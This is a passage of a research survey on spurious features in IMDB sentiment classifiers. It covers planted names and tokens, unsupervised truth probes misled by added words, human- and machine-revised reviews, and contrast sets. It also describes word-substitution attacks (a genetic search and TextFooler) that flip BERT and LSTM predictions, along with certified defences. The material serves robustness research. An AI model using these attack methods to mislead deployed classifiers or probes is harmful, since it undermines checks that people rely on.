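Switching off the heads reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with the original names by less than a point. The improvement was uneven, and accuracy on negative reviews with the "Good" actor was still only 61.8%, compared with 73.1% on the same reviews with their original actors.

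Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 makes a premature decision before it has processed the whole review, but "decision" is too strong a word. The information GPT-2 stores at a word's position depends only on that word and the ones before it, so a label signal at the actor's name must form without the text that follows. The final prediction, however, combines this signal with others, and the remaining text can outweigh it. More than half of the positive reviews with the "Bad" actor still received the right label.

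### Misleading a probe with irrelevant text

In the experiments above, the classifier learned a planted link during training. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) instead added text to the prompts and left the language models unchanged. It tested a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. Researchers want such probes because a model's answers can conflict with information in its activations.

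Burns and colleagues introduced the probe in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It needs no correct labels. For each review, the experimenter writes one prompt ending in "positive" (x⁺) and another ending in "negative" (x⁻), and records the model's activations for both. The probe converts each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true. Exactly one of the two statements should be true, so training minimizes this loss, summed over all reviews:

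L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for assigning 0.5 to both. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss is 0.25 if both are 0.5, and zero if one is 1 and the other is 0. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

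Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can bring both terms of its training loss to zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the reviews, such as whether the film is a comedy or whether the review has an even number of words. Let *h* be 1 for reviews with the property and 0 for the rest. A probe that outputs p(x⁺) = *h* and p(x⁻) = 1 − *h* gives one probability of 1 and one of 0 for every review, so both terms are zero. The proof shows only that such a solution exists, and training might not find it, so they also ran experiments.

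In the first experiment, researchers added "Banana" to the end of the prompts for a random half of the IMDB reviews and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, the probe's accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%. Many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting values, produced a probe that separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two standard methods for finding groups in data also detected the added words instead of the sentiment.

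In the second experiment, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion of the review. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions showed a similar effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe in the second result may only detect whether the word for Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, so the result doesn't establish that the probe tracks what she believes. The experiments also score the probes, not the labels that the language models would have given. A probe trained with the correct labels on the same kind of activations still recovered the sentiment, so the models had represented it, but the unsupervised probe picked up a more prominent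 feature.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to repair the probe. In their explanation, "Banana" misleads it because the model also represents combinations, such as "positive" followed by "Banana", which differ between the two prompts for a review. The word itself appears in both prompts, so it should cancel out. The original method subtracts one average from all the prompts ending in "positive" and another from all those ending in "negative", which leaves the combinations in place.

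Their repair averages the activations of each review's two prompts and groups reviews with similar averages. The groups should reflect features such as "Banana" but not sentiment, because each average includes both possible answers. The method then subtracts each group's averages from its activations before training the probe. The table gives accuracy on IMDB sentiment for Mistral-7B, a smaller language model.

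| Probe | "Banana"-type words, original | "Banana"-type words, repaired | Alice's opinion, original | Alice's opinion, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Burns and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Simpler method (largest direction of variation) | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Probe trained with labels | 0.94 | not applicable | 0.85 | not applicable |

The repair recovers much of the lost accuracy, but on the "Banana"-type words the probes still score well below the one trained with labels. The repair hardly helps the simpler method with Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues found that Alice's opinion distracted the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Most of the original probes for Mistral-7B scored near chance on sentiment, but only a few predicted her opinion.

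The repair does not distinguish what a model represents as true from what it represents a character as believing. Laurito and colleagues tested this on a dataset of true and false claims by adding instructions to a fictional professor. Probe accuracy depended on the wording of the prompt about as much with the repair as without it.

### From planted features to natural ones

Planting a feature shows what a classifier can learn from a link of a given strength, but not whether the IMDB dataset contains natural links that strong. A simple calculation suggests that it does for names. In the study by Eshuijs and colleagues, the weakest link with a reported effect was a name that appeared in about 25 reviews, 80% of which had the same label. If a name had no connection to quality and appeared in 25 independent reviews, at least 20 would share a label by chance about 0.4% of the time, so a thousand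 such names would include about four with a link this strong.

The real number is probably higher, because reviews of the same film tend to have the same sentiment. A supporting actor could reach this level through one well-liked film. But the 4-point effect came from two-sentence reviews, and only a test on full reviews would show how much these names matter in longer text.

The way experimenters plant a feature also affects how much a classifier relies on it. Typed ratings are probably nearly as common and reliable in IMDB reviews as the tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted. Yet BERT followed the planted tokens almost every time, while switching a rating to the opposite extreme changed only 38% of its predictions. This is probably because about half of the reviews with planted tokens had labels that contradicted their text, so BERT had to learn to ignore the text. A real rating usually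 agrees with the prose around it, and BERT can learn from both.

An artificial token such as #0 also differs from an ordinary word because everything BERT learns about it comes from the altered training set. The word "horror" already has many associations from pretraining and appears in reviews alongside other words that predict the label. Real actors' names are more realistic in this respect, but the experimenter still assigns them independently of the rest of the review. A name that occurs naturally in a review is associated with a genre, a director and a period, so a classifier may rely on those instead of the name.

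These differences also affect tests of detection methods. Before looking for ratings, Ebert and colleagues tried their clustering method on two-token rules that they had planted in SST-2. One cluster contained all 227 planted examples and nothing else. On IMDB, the best cluster contained only half of the reviews with ratings. Ebert and colleagues attribute the weaker result to natural patterns being subtler and less consistently tied to a label. A method may therefore miss many natural features even if it finds every planted token, but one that misses a planted token that decides the label is a poor choice for finding natural features.

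## Reviews rewritten by people to reverse the sentiment

Rewriting a review to reverse only its opinion tests whether a classifier relies on features that occur naturally in reviews, rather than on a name or token that an experimenter chose to plant. If someone turns a hostile review of a horror film into an admiring one, the genre, cast and plot stay the same, so a classifier that relies on them will tend to repeat the old label. Kaushik and colleagues, who proposed the causal definition of a spurious feature, paid people to rewrite IMDB reviews in this way. Researchers have since used the revised reviews to test and train classifiers, but they disagree about how much the training helps.

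### How workers revised the reviews

Kaushik and colleagues took the 25,000 training reviews, dropped the longest 20% to keep the editing manageable, and drew 2,500 of the rest at random, half of them positive. They gave each review to two Mechanical Turk workers and asked each to edit it so that the opposite label fit, keep the text coherent, and make no unnecessary changes.

Over four weeks, the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2% because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. They approved no revision for 60 of the reviews. For each of the other 2,440, they chose one revision at random. They divided the pairs of original and revised reviews into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation (choosing a classifier's settings) and 488 for testing.

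A revision took about five minutes and paid 65 cents, or $7.80 an hour. At that rate, revising each of 2,500 reviews twice would cost $3,250. The whole study cost $10,778, including the cost of a similar set of sentence pairs for natural language inference.

Workers made eight common types of edit. They replaced adjectives, inserted adjectives, inserted whole phrases, added qualifiers such as "only slightly", changed ratings written in the review, presented a fact as something the film was only supposed to achieve, hinted at sarcasm, or took a different view of the same fact. For example, one worker inserted "predictable" before "landscape and setting".

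Two workers editing the same review usually changed different words. Kaushik and colleagues measured how much the workers' edits overlapped with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of word positions that both workers changed divided by the number that at least one of them changed. It was 25.5% overall, which means that two workers who each changed 50 words would have about 20 in common. The similarity fell from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens to 16.2% for those over 300, presumably because a long review offers more places to reverse the opinion.

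A revision is one of many ways to reverse a review. The worker may leave some of the original praise or criticism unchanged, so the edits don't necessarily identify every word that expresses the reviewer's opinion.

### Accuracy on original and revised reviews

The table shows accuracy on the 488 original test reviews and on their revised versions. The linear model is a bag-of-words support vector machine that gives extra weight to rarer words.

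| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, revised | LSTM, original | LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
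| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 86.3% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 88.7% | 79.5% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

After training on 1,700 original reviews, the linear model does no better than random guessing on revised ones. BERT's accuracy falls by only 5.2 points, which means it classifies about 25 fewer reviews correctly. With so few test reviews, BERT's true loss could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points.

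Training BERT on both original and revised reviews raises its accuracy on revised reviews to 95.1%. The fairest comparison is with BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews, which is the same amount of training data. Replacing half of those originals with revised reviews raises accuracy by 9.0 points on the revised test reviews and lowers it by 1.7 points on the original ones.

Training on more original reviews also helps. With 19,000 originals and no revised reviews, BERT scores 88.3% on the revised test set, nearly half of the way from 82.2% to 95.1%. But its accuracy on original reviews rises too, so the gap between the two test sets stays close to 5 points. The linear model gains 9.9 points on revised reviews, compared with BERT's 6.1, but reaches only 60.9%.

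### What the fall in accuracy shows

A low score on revised reviews shows that the unedited text strongly influences a classifier's predictions. Suppose a bag-of-words classifier's weights add up to 4 for a positive review, with 2 coming from words that a worker later replaces and 2 from the rest of the review. If the replacements contribute −2, the new total is 0, and the classifier gives each label a 50% chance.

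The unedited text includes genre words and actors' names, but it can also include praise, and relying on that praise is not a fault. Classifying some revisions also takes more than counting words. One worker suggested sarcasm by putting quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic", which a classifier that ignores punctuation would still count as praise. The linear model's 29-point loss therefore reflects both its reliance on spurious features and its inability to handle context.

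To test whether the unedited text alone predicts sentiment, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews. A linear model trained on the remaining text scored 57.8% on complete reviews and an LSTM scored 60.2%, so that text weakly predicts the label. BERT scored 49.2%, possibly because the deletions left broken sentences unlike those in the test reviews.

The change in the weights of genre words such as "horror" and "romantic" is the clearest sign that revised reviews counteract spurious correlations. The combined data contain a positive and a negative version of each horror review, so "horror" no longer predicts sentiment and loses its large negative weight.

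This result follows almost automatically from the design. Any word that workers never change becomes equally common under both labels, whether it is spurious or not. For example, if "great" occurs in 100 positive originals and no negative ones, and workers leave it in 50 of the revisions, only 67% of the reviews containing "great" in the combined data are positive. A genuine opinion word therefore also predicts the label less reliably.

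The revised reviews have their own correlations. The horror reviews that workers rewrote were mostly negative, so "horror" goes with praise in the revised set. A linear model trained only on revised reviews scores 58.3% on originals, so the failure occurs in both directions. BERT is less affected, but its accuracy still drops from 90.8% on revised reviews to 80.4% on originals.

Revised reviews are also unusual text. BERT can tell them from originals with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They can also be easier to classify. The linear model scores 91.2% on revised reviews after training on 1,700 of them, but only 80.0% on originals after training on 1,700 originals. Workers often inserted the same plain words, such as "great", "best" and "amazing", when making a review positive. Part of BERT's gain from training on revised reviews may come from learning how these workers write.

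The choice of test reviews may also enlarge the gap. All 2,440 originals come from the training half of IMDB, and Kaushik and colleagues do not mention keeping films separate when they divided their sample. Reviews of the same film could therefore be in both the training and test sets, which Maas and colleagues had prevented in the full dataset. A classifier that associates characters' names with a sentiment could then be more accurate on the original test reviews and less accurate on the revised versions.

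Nobody should use these revised reviews to test a classifier trained on the full IMDB training half, because the classifier would already have trained on the originals with the opposite labels.

### Results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp text

Text that no worker edited is a better test of whether training on revised reviews improves a classifier. Kaushik and colleagues tested their classifiers on Twitter posts, Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of products such as appliances, software, and beauty goods. They compared classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews with classifiers trained on 1,700 originals plus their revised versions.

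These test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative labels, so a classifier that leaned towards the more common label had an advantage. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison on test sets with equal numbers of each label.

| Test text and classifier | First study, originals only | First study, with revised reviews | Balanced test, originals only | Balanced test, with revised reviews |
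|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, BERT | 80.0% | 85.1% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Amazon, linear | 74.7% | 77.1% | 74.5% | 79.3% |
| Twitter, BERT | 79.3% | 82.9% | 72.6% | 82.8% |
| Twitter, linear | 61.2% | 66.5% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| Yelp, BERT | 85.3% | 89.4% | 84.3% | 86.6% |
| Yelp, linear | 81.8% | 87.6% | 81.9% | 85.6% |

Training with revised reviews gave the better score in 14 of 15 comparisons in the first study and in all 12 in the second. The size of the benefit is less certain. With balanced labels, the gain on Amazon reviews for naive Bayes, another simple word-counting classifier, fell from 15.7 points to 4.3, while BERT's gain on Twitter rose from 3.6 points to 10.2.

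A stronger classifier benefits less from training on the revised reviews. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa on 8,173 sentences from the original training reviews, then repeated the training with some of them replaced by sentences from the revised reviews. Averaged over 30 training runs, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.3% on Twitter and from 90.4% to 91.9% on Amazon, but fell from 94.7% to 94.5% on Yelp.

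These comparisons keep the amount of training data equal, which isolates the effect of the revisions. But IMDB already has 25,000 training reviews with free labels from star scores, so paying for revised reviews is worthwhile only if they still help a classifier that trains on all 25,000. Adding revised reviews to 19,000 originals left BERT's accuracy on original reviews unchanged, though results with that many originals exist only for film reviews.

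### A contrast set written by experts

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers rewrite the same 488 test reviews to compare experts' edits with those of the crowd workers. Three people spent about 70 hours on these reviews and 100 validation reviews, or roughly seven minutes per review including checks. Their small edits reversed the label but kept the review coherent and factually consistent. In one review, "extremely tolerant" became "extremely amused" and "quite sick" became "quite happy".

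The rewritten reviews form a contrast set, a group of slightly altered examples used to test whether a classifier changes its answer when it should. BERT scored 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones. Researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews, using samples of at least 100 reviews, so the edited reviews were not noticeably harder for people.

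The experts' edits are harder for BERT than the crowd workers'. Gardner and colleagues used the same BERT setup and training data as Kaushik and colleagues, and their accuracy of 93.8% on the original reviews suggests that they used the version trained on 19,000 reviews. That version scored 88.3% on the crowd workers' revisions. Howard and colleagues found a similar difference with RoBERTa, which scored 92.1% on the crowd workers' revisions and 86.9% on the experts' without training on revised text.

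Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of pairs in which the classifier labels both the original and the edited review correctly. BERT's consistency was 77.8%. Apart from rounding, this is the lowest value possible given its accuracy of 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edited reviews (93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0).

In nearly all of the 22% of pairs that BERT failed, it therefore gave both versions of the review the same label, getting one right and the other wrong. One would expect this if the unedited text determined the prediction. But that text may contain leftover opinions as well as spurious features, as in the crowd workers' revisions.

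Gardner and colleagues intended contrast sets only for testing. They provided no matching edits for training, because a classifier could learn simple rules from those too. They also note that a contrast set can reveal a classifier's faults but cannot show that it has none, since nobody can write every variation of a review.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and IMDB had the second-highest consistency. The lowest was 8.0%, for a dataset of questions about time, though the figures are not strictly comparable. They conclude that existing models already handled the intended task relatively well for IMDB but could still improve.

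### Why revised reviews might reduce reliance on spurious features

In their second study, Kaushik and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain why training on revised reviews could help. Let x₁ be the opinion expressed in a review, x₂ its genre, and y its sentiment label, all treated as continuous numbers. A hidden factor z, such as the film's audience, affects both opinion and genre:

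x₁ = bz + u₁, x₂ = cz + u₂, y = ax₁ + u₃

The u terms are independent random variation. Genre has no direct effect on the label, but the two are correlated because z affects both. If a linear model can measure x₁ exactly, training gives opinion a weight of *a* and genre a weight of 0, because genre adds no information about the label once the opinion is known.

A real classifier cannot measure opinion exactly, because it has to learn from a limited number of reviews how words express it. The model represents this by adding random error with variance v to x₁. If a, b and c are 1 and all the other variances are 1, the weights become

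opinion: 3/(3 + 2v), genre: v/(3 + 2v)

With no error, the weights on opinion and genre are 1 and 0. They are 0.6 and 0.2 when v = 1, and equal when v = 3. The model relies more on genre when it measures the opinion less accurately.

Pairing each review with its revised version removes the correlation between genre and label, so the weight on genre should be zero even if the model measures the opinion badly. Kaushik and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they assume that the label causes the text, as a reviewer's sentiment does. They admit that real text is much less orderly than the model.

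To test the idea on real text, the researchers replaced words in the original training reviews with random words, then retrained the classifiers. In one version they replaced only words that workers had edited, and in another only words that workers had left alone. The table shows how accuracy changed after they replaced all the edited words or all the unedited ones.

| Words replaced | Linear, IMDB | Linear, Yelp | BERT, IMDB | BERT, Yelp |
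|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by workers | −11 points | −28.7 points | −18.4 points | −31.4 points |
| Left alone by workers | −10 points | +1.5 points | −16.1 points | −13.6 points |

The edited words matter more on Yelp, as the theory predicts, even though they make up a smaller part of each review. The unedited words help the linear model only on IMDB, which suggests that what it learned from them was specific to film reviews.

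BERT's result fits this explanation less well. Replacing the unedited words lowers its accuracy on Yelp by 13.6 points, so those words cannot all be misleading. They may include opinions that the workers left alone, or BERT may learn poorly from text that is mostly random words.

### The problem of incomplete edits

The mathematical explanation assumes that workers change everything that expresses sentiment. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) examines cases where they don't. If workers never change a feature that expresses sentiment, it appears equally often under both labels, so a classifier trained on the reviews learns to treat it as spurious. For example, if workers reversed reviews only by changing adjectives, a classifier might learn to ignore remarks such as "I walked out after an hour".

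Joshi and He prove that incomplete edits can be worse than none. In their model, genuine features (the edited group and the unedited group together) and spurious features predict the label equally well during training, but the spurious ones are useless at test time. Let m be the edited group's share of the genuine features' total squared strength. Training on edited data gives a larger error than ordinary training if

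m < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77

Edits would therefore have to cover at least about three-quarters of the genuine signal to guarantee that they do no harm. The exact threshold depends on the model's assumptions and does not apply directly to film reviews.

Joshi and He also tested the idea on real data, though not on IMDB. They trained RoBERTa on 1,400 sentence pairs for natural language inference. When all the edits were insertions, it scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. When trained on the same number of unedited pairs, it scored 74.9% and 69.3%, so training on insertions improved its score on insertions but lowered its score on negation edits.

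*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reaches a similarly sceptical conclusion for the same task. Adding edited examples improved accuracy on other datasets, but no more than adding a similar number of unedited ones, and it sometimes made classifiers less robust. The paper concludes that there is no obvious reason to collect edits as training data if writing a new example takes as long as editing an old one.

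Workers disagreed about where to edit long film reviews, so an opinion word that one worker left alone may have been changed by another. Across 1,700 reviews, most common opinion words should keep some of their weight. This may be why training on revised reviews works better than training on the same number of ordinary ones in the IMDB experiments, while revised sentence pairs show no such advantage in the inference study. However, cost is a stronger objection to revising film reviews than to revising sentence pairs, because the ordinary reviews already have labels.

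### Revisions written by programs

Programs could make revisions much cheaper. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, reverse reviews by replacing opinion words with their antonyms:

1. They train a bag-of-words classifier and list the words with large weights.
2. For each word, they look for two texts with opposite labels that are nearly identical apart from one such word in each, such as "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film". If BERT's representations of the remaining text are similar enough, they treat the word as a genuine sign of sentiment.
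3. They look up antonyms and keep those whose weights have the opposite sign.
4. They replace every selected word in a review with an antonym and reverse the label.

The second step selected 32 words, and people judged 27 of them to be genuine. Wang and Culotta then tested the method on the reviews from Kaushik and colleagues, though they credit the original data to Pang and Lee. The table gives the accuracy of their bag-of-words classifier.

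| Added to the 1,700 original reviews | Originals | Revised by people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Antonym versions, words chosen by the program | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Antonym versions, 282 words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% |
| Revisions written by people | 81.8% | 86.9% |

With 282 chosen words, the program nearly matches human revisions on the revised test reviews. Most of the benefit comes from the first 100 words, and a person could list those far faster than rewrite 1,700 reviews. But the automatic versions lower accuracy on original reviews by 4 to 7 points. Wang and Culotta attribute this to the classifier relying less on spurious correlations that still hold in the original test set. That cannot be the whole reason, because human revisions don't cause such a loss. Replacing words without regard to context probably also leaves some reviews with the wrong label.

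The results depend on the choice of classifier. In the first row, this bag-of-words classifier, trained without revised reviews, scores 61.5% on the revised test set, while the linear model of Kaushik and colleagues, trained on the same 1,707 reviews, scores 51.0%.

Kaushik and colleagues tried four programs, dating from 2017 to 2020, that rewrite text to reverse its sentiment. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 80.0% when trained on 3,400 originals alone, and between 61.8% and 78.4% when trained on originals plus one program's revisions. With human revisions instead, it scored 83.3%.

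Howard and colleagues let a language model rewrite sentences more freely. They used one version of GPT-2 trained only on positive text and another trained only on negative text. To reverse a negative sentence, the positive version writes a new one that must include the original's main topics, such as "plot devices". The table compares the results for RoBERTa, with 8,173 training sentences in every row. The variant of their method in the table also keeps the longest neutral opening of each sentence.

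| Source of revised sentences | Original reviews | Crowd workers' revisions | Experts' contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| Antonym replacement | 92.7% | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| GPT-2 | 92.9% | 94.8% | 90.0% |
| Crowd workers | 93.1% | 96.1% | 92.8% |

GPT-2's sentences helped about half as much as the crowd workers' on the contrast set, and just as much on Amazon. When the researchers checked a random sample of GPT-2's sentences, only about half had changed sentiment, so many of the added training labels must have been wrong or doubtful. The improvement may come partly from more varied wording, and not only from separating opinion from the rest of the text.

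*AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses T5, much as MiCE does, to replace the words that most influence a classifier so that the opposite label applies. It then discards any revision that the classifier doesn't assign to the intended label. This removes many failed revisions, but both the choice of words and the filtering depend on a classifier that may rely on spurious features. If the classifier associates "horror" with negative sentiment, a revision that changes the genre and not the opinion could pass the filter. *AutoCAD* reports results comparable to those from human revisions, but only for natural language inference, and its sentiment experiments used SST-2 instead of IMDB.

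### How well the tests still separate classifiers

Scores on the revised reviews and the contrast set still separate weak classifiers from strong ones, and classifiers trained only on original reviews from those trained on revised text. When Howard and colleagues added all of the crowd workers' sentences instead of keeping the amount of training data fixed, RoBERTa reached 97.3% on the revised reviews and 95.2% on the contrast set. The contrast set result is already slightly higher than the 93.9% that people scored on a sample of that set.

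Those scores leave little room for improvement. At 95% accuracy, a classifier mislabels only about 24 of the 488 reviews. Two classifiers would have to differ by nearly 3 percentage points, or about 13 reviews, for chance to be an unlikely explanation, although a smaller gap could be convincing if they made mostly the same mistakes. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mislabel fewer than 4% of ordinary IMDB reviews without training on the labels. They would probably score near the top of both tests too, but their accuracy on ordinary reviews does not prove it.

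A high score from a recent language model would also be hard to interpret, because both sets have been public since about 2020 and the model may have trained on them. A new set of revisions, written for recent reviews and kept private, would avoid this problem. It would need to be larger, too. With 5,000 pairs, it could distinguish two classifiers whose accuracies are around 95% and differ by about 0.9 points.

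## Replacing words with synonyms to test stability

Synonym tests check whether a classifier keeps its prediction when a review's wording changes but its sentiment doesn't. For example, replacing "film" with "movie" and "funny" with "amusing" leaves the reviewer's opinion the same, so the prediction should stay the same too, unlike when people revised IMDB reviews to reverse the sentiment. Researchers usually look for the worst case, the combination of synonyms most likely to change the prediction. They call a program that searches for this combination a word-substitution attack, even when they only use it for testing.

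### The number of versions

A long review has far too many versions to check. Suppose 40 of its words can each be kept or replaced with one of four synonyms. The review then has 5⁴⁰ versions, or about 9 × 10²⁷, and a computer that classified a million per second would need about 290 trillion years to check them all. A short sentence with four such words has only 5⁴ = 625 versions, so a computer could check every one.

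Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) report in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that replacing words with synonyms from their list can produce 10³¹ versions of the median IMDB review, and a maximum of 10²⁷¹ versions of a single review.

An attack tries only a tiny fraction of the allowed versions of a review. Finding one that changes the prediction shows that the classifier is unstable on that review, but if the attack finds none, an untested version might still change the prediction. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, the share of reviews that a classifier labels correctly in every allowed version.

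### Two attacks from 2018 and 2019

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The algorithm starts with 60 copies of a review, each with one word replaced. It is more likely to keep copies that bring the classifier closer to the wrong label. It combines pairs of these, taking each word at random from one or the other, and then replaces another word in the result. The search fails if it needs more than 20 rounds or would have to change more than 20% of the words.

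Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a faster attack. It deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's confidence depends on that word. Starting with the most influential word, it tries close synonyms until one changes the prediction. If none does, it keeps the one that lowers confidence most and moves on to the next word. It rejects any replacement that changes the text's meaning too much, as scored by a separate program.

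Both attacks need only the classifier's predictions and confidence scores. The table shows their results on IMDB. A CNN (convolutional neural network) detects patterns in short runs of words.

| Attack | Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | LSTM | 100% (by selection) | 3% | 14.7% |
| TextFooler | CNN | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| TextFooler | LSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
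| TextFooler | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

The first row starts at 100% because Alzantot and colleagues attacked only reviews that the LSTM had classified correctly. They cut reviews to 100 words, and their genetic attack changed about 15 words in a 100-word excerpt. TextFooler changed about 13 words in an average review to mislead BERT, and about 8 to mislead the CNN.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Neither study covers the prompted language models that score about 96% on ordinary IMDB reviews.

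### Whether the altered reviews keep their meaning

A changed prediction is a mistake only if the altered review still expresses the same opinion, and many of the replacements are poor synonyms. In one review that Jia and colleagues print, Jim Carrey shines in a beautiful movie, but in the altered version he "stars in this handsome movie". In another, a "bad" Christmas film becomes "wicked".

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label the sentiment of 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also rated how different the altered reviews were from the originals, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which Alzantot and colleagues call a small difference, although it is close to the middle of the scale.

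*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) argues that people may call two long texts similar just because they differ in only a few words. Its raters instead judged whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the paper set 4 as the minimum acceptable average. On IMDB, TextFooler's changes averaged 3.41 and the genetic attack's 2.70. According to a grammar checker, 53% of TextFooler's altered reviews had more errors than the originals, compared with 32% of the genetic attack's.

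Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement, up from 0.5, and at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences. They also added the grammar checker. The average rating for meaning on IMDB rose to 4.06, and the share of successful attacks on BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9%.

The limit on word similarity lowered the success rate the most. Without it, the rate went back up to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the limit on sentence similarity and only 15.0% without the grammar checker. Grammatical errors therefore explain very little of TextFooler's original success.

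Even the stricter attack reveals a weakness in BERT. If BERT labels 90.9% of ordinary reviews correctly and the attack succeeds on 13.9% of those, BERT's accuracy drops to about 78%. Some of the successful attacks may still change a review's meaning, since 4.06 is only an average. But the attack may also miss some good synonyms because its limits are so strict.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran four attacks on BERT, using news items and short Yelp reviews instead of IMDB. They showed people individual replacements with a few words of context and asked whether each one preserved the meaning. TextFooler did best, but people at least "somewhat agreed" that its replacements preserved the meaning in only 24% of cases.

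Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every replacement preserves the meaning. If each replacement independently has a 24% chance of preserving it, an attack is valid 24% of the time with one replacement, 5.8% with two, and 1.4% with three. They estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid. A typical TextFooler attack on an IMDB review changes about 13 words, so almost none would be valid by this standard.

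That standard is too strict for judging a sentiment classifier, because a replacement can change the meaning of a phrase without changing the opinion the review expresses. For example, a review that calls the film boring still does so after "electric planes" becomes "electricity airplanes". *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) reports that people gave altered IMDB reviews their original labels 94% of the time. This is compatible with the low ratings for meaning, because readers can often recognise a hostile review even after a program has garbled several of its sentences.

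Jin and colleagues' results also suggest that altered reviews usually keep their sentiment. BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the altered IMDB reviews that had misled the CNN, close to its accuracy on ordinary reviews, so the CNN's errors were mostly due to its own sensitivity to wording.

People can also write altered reviews that sound natural. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) includes a negative IMDb review in which a person replaced "trouble sleeping" with "difficulty resting" and made several similar changes. The classifier then labeled the review positive. Readers gave the altered review 4.3 for naturalness, the original 4.5, and a version generated by a genetic attack 1.5. This is only one example, and the person also replaced "dullest" with the milder "simplest", but readers still considered the review clearly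 negative.

### Proving that no listed synonym changes the prediction

Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which calculates a range that must contain the classifier's score for every allowed version of a review, without searching through the versions one by one. If the whole range is on the correct side of the boundary between the labels, the prediction is certified, meaning that no combination of listed synonyms can change it.

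A toy classifier turns each word of the three-word review "Great cast, slow" into a number. It multiplies these numbers by weights of 2, 1 and −1, adds the results, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. The original score is 2 × 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.7 = 1.2. The table shows what happens when each word can be replaced with any of its synonyms.

| Word | Number | Range over its synonyms | Weight | Lowest contribution | Highest contribution |
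|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| cast | 0.1 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| slow | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Every version scores between 0.3 and 1.5, so the prediction is certified as positive. If "great" had a weaker synonym with the number 0.4, the lowest total would be −0.1 and the prediction could not be certified.

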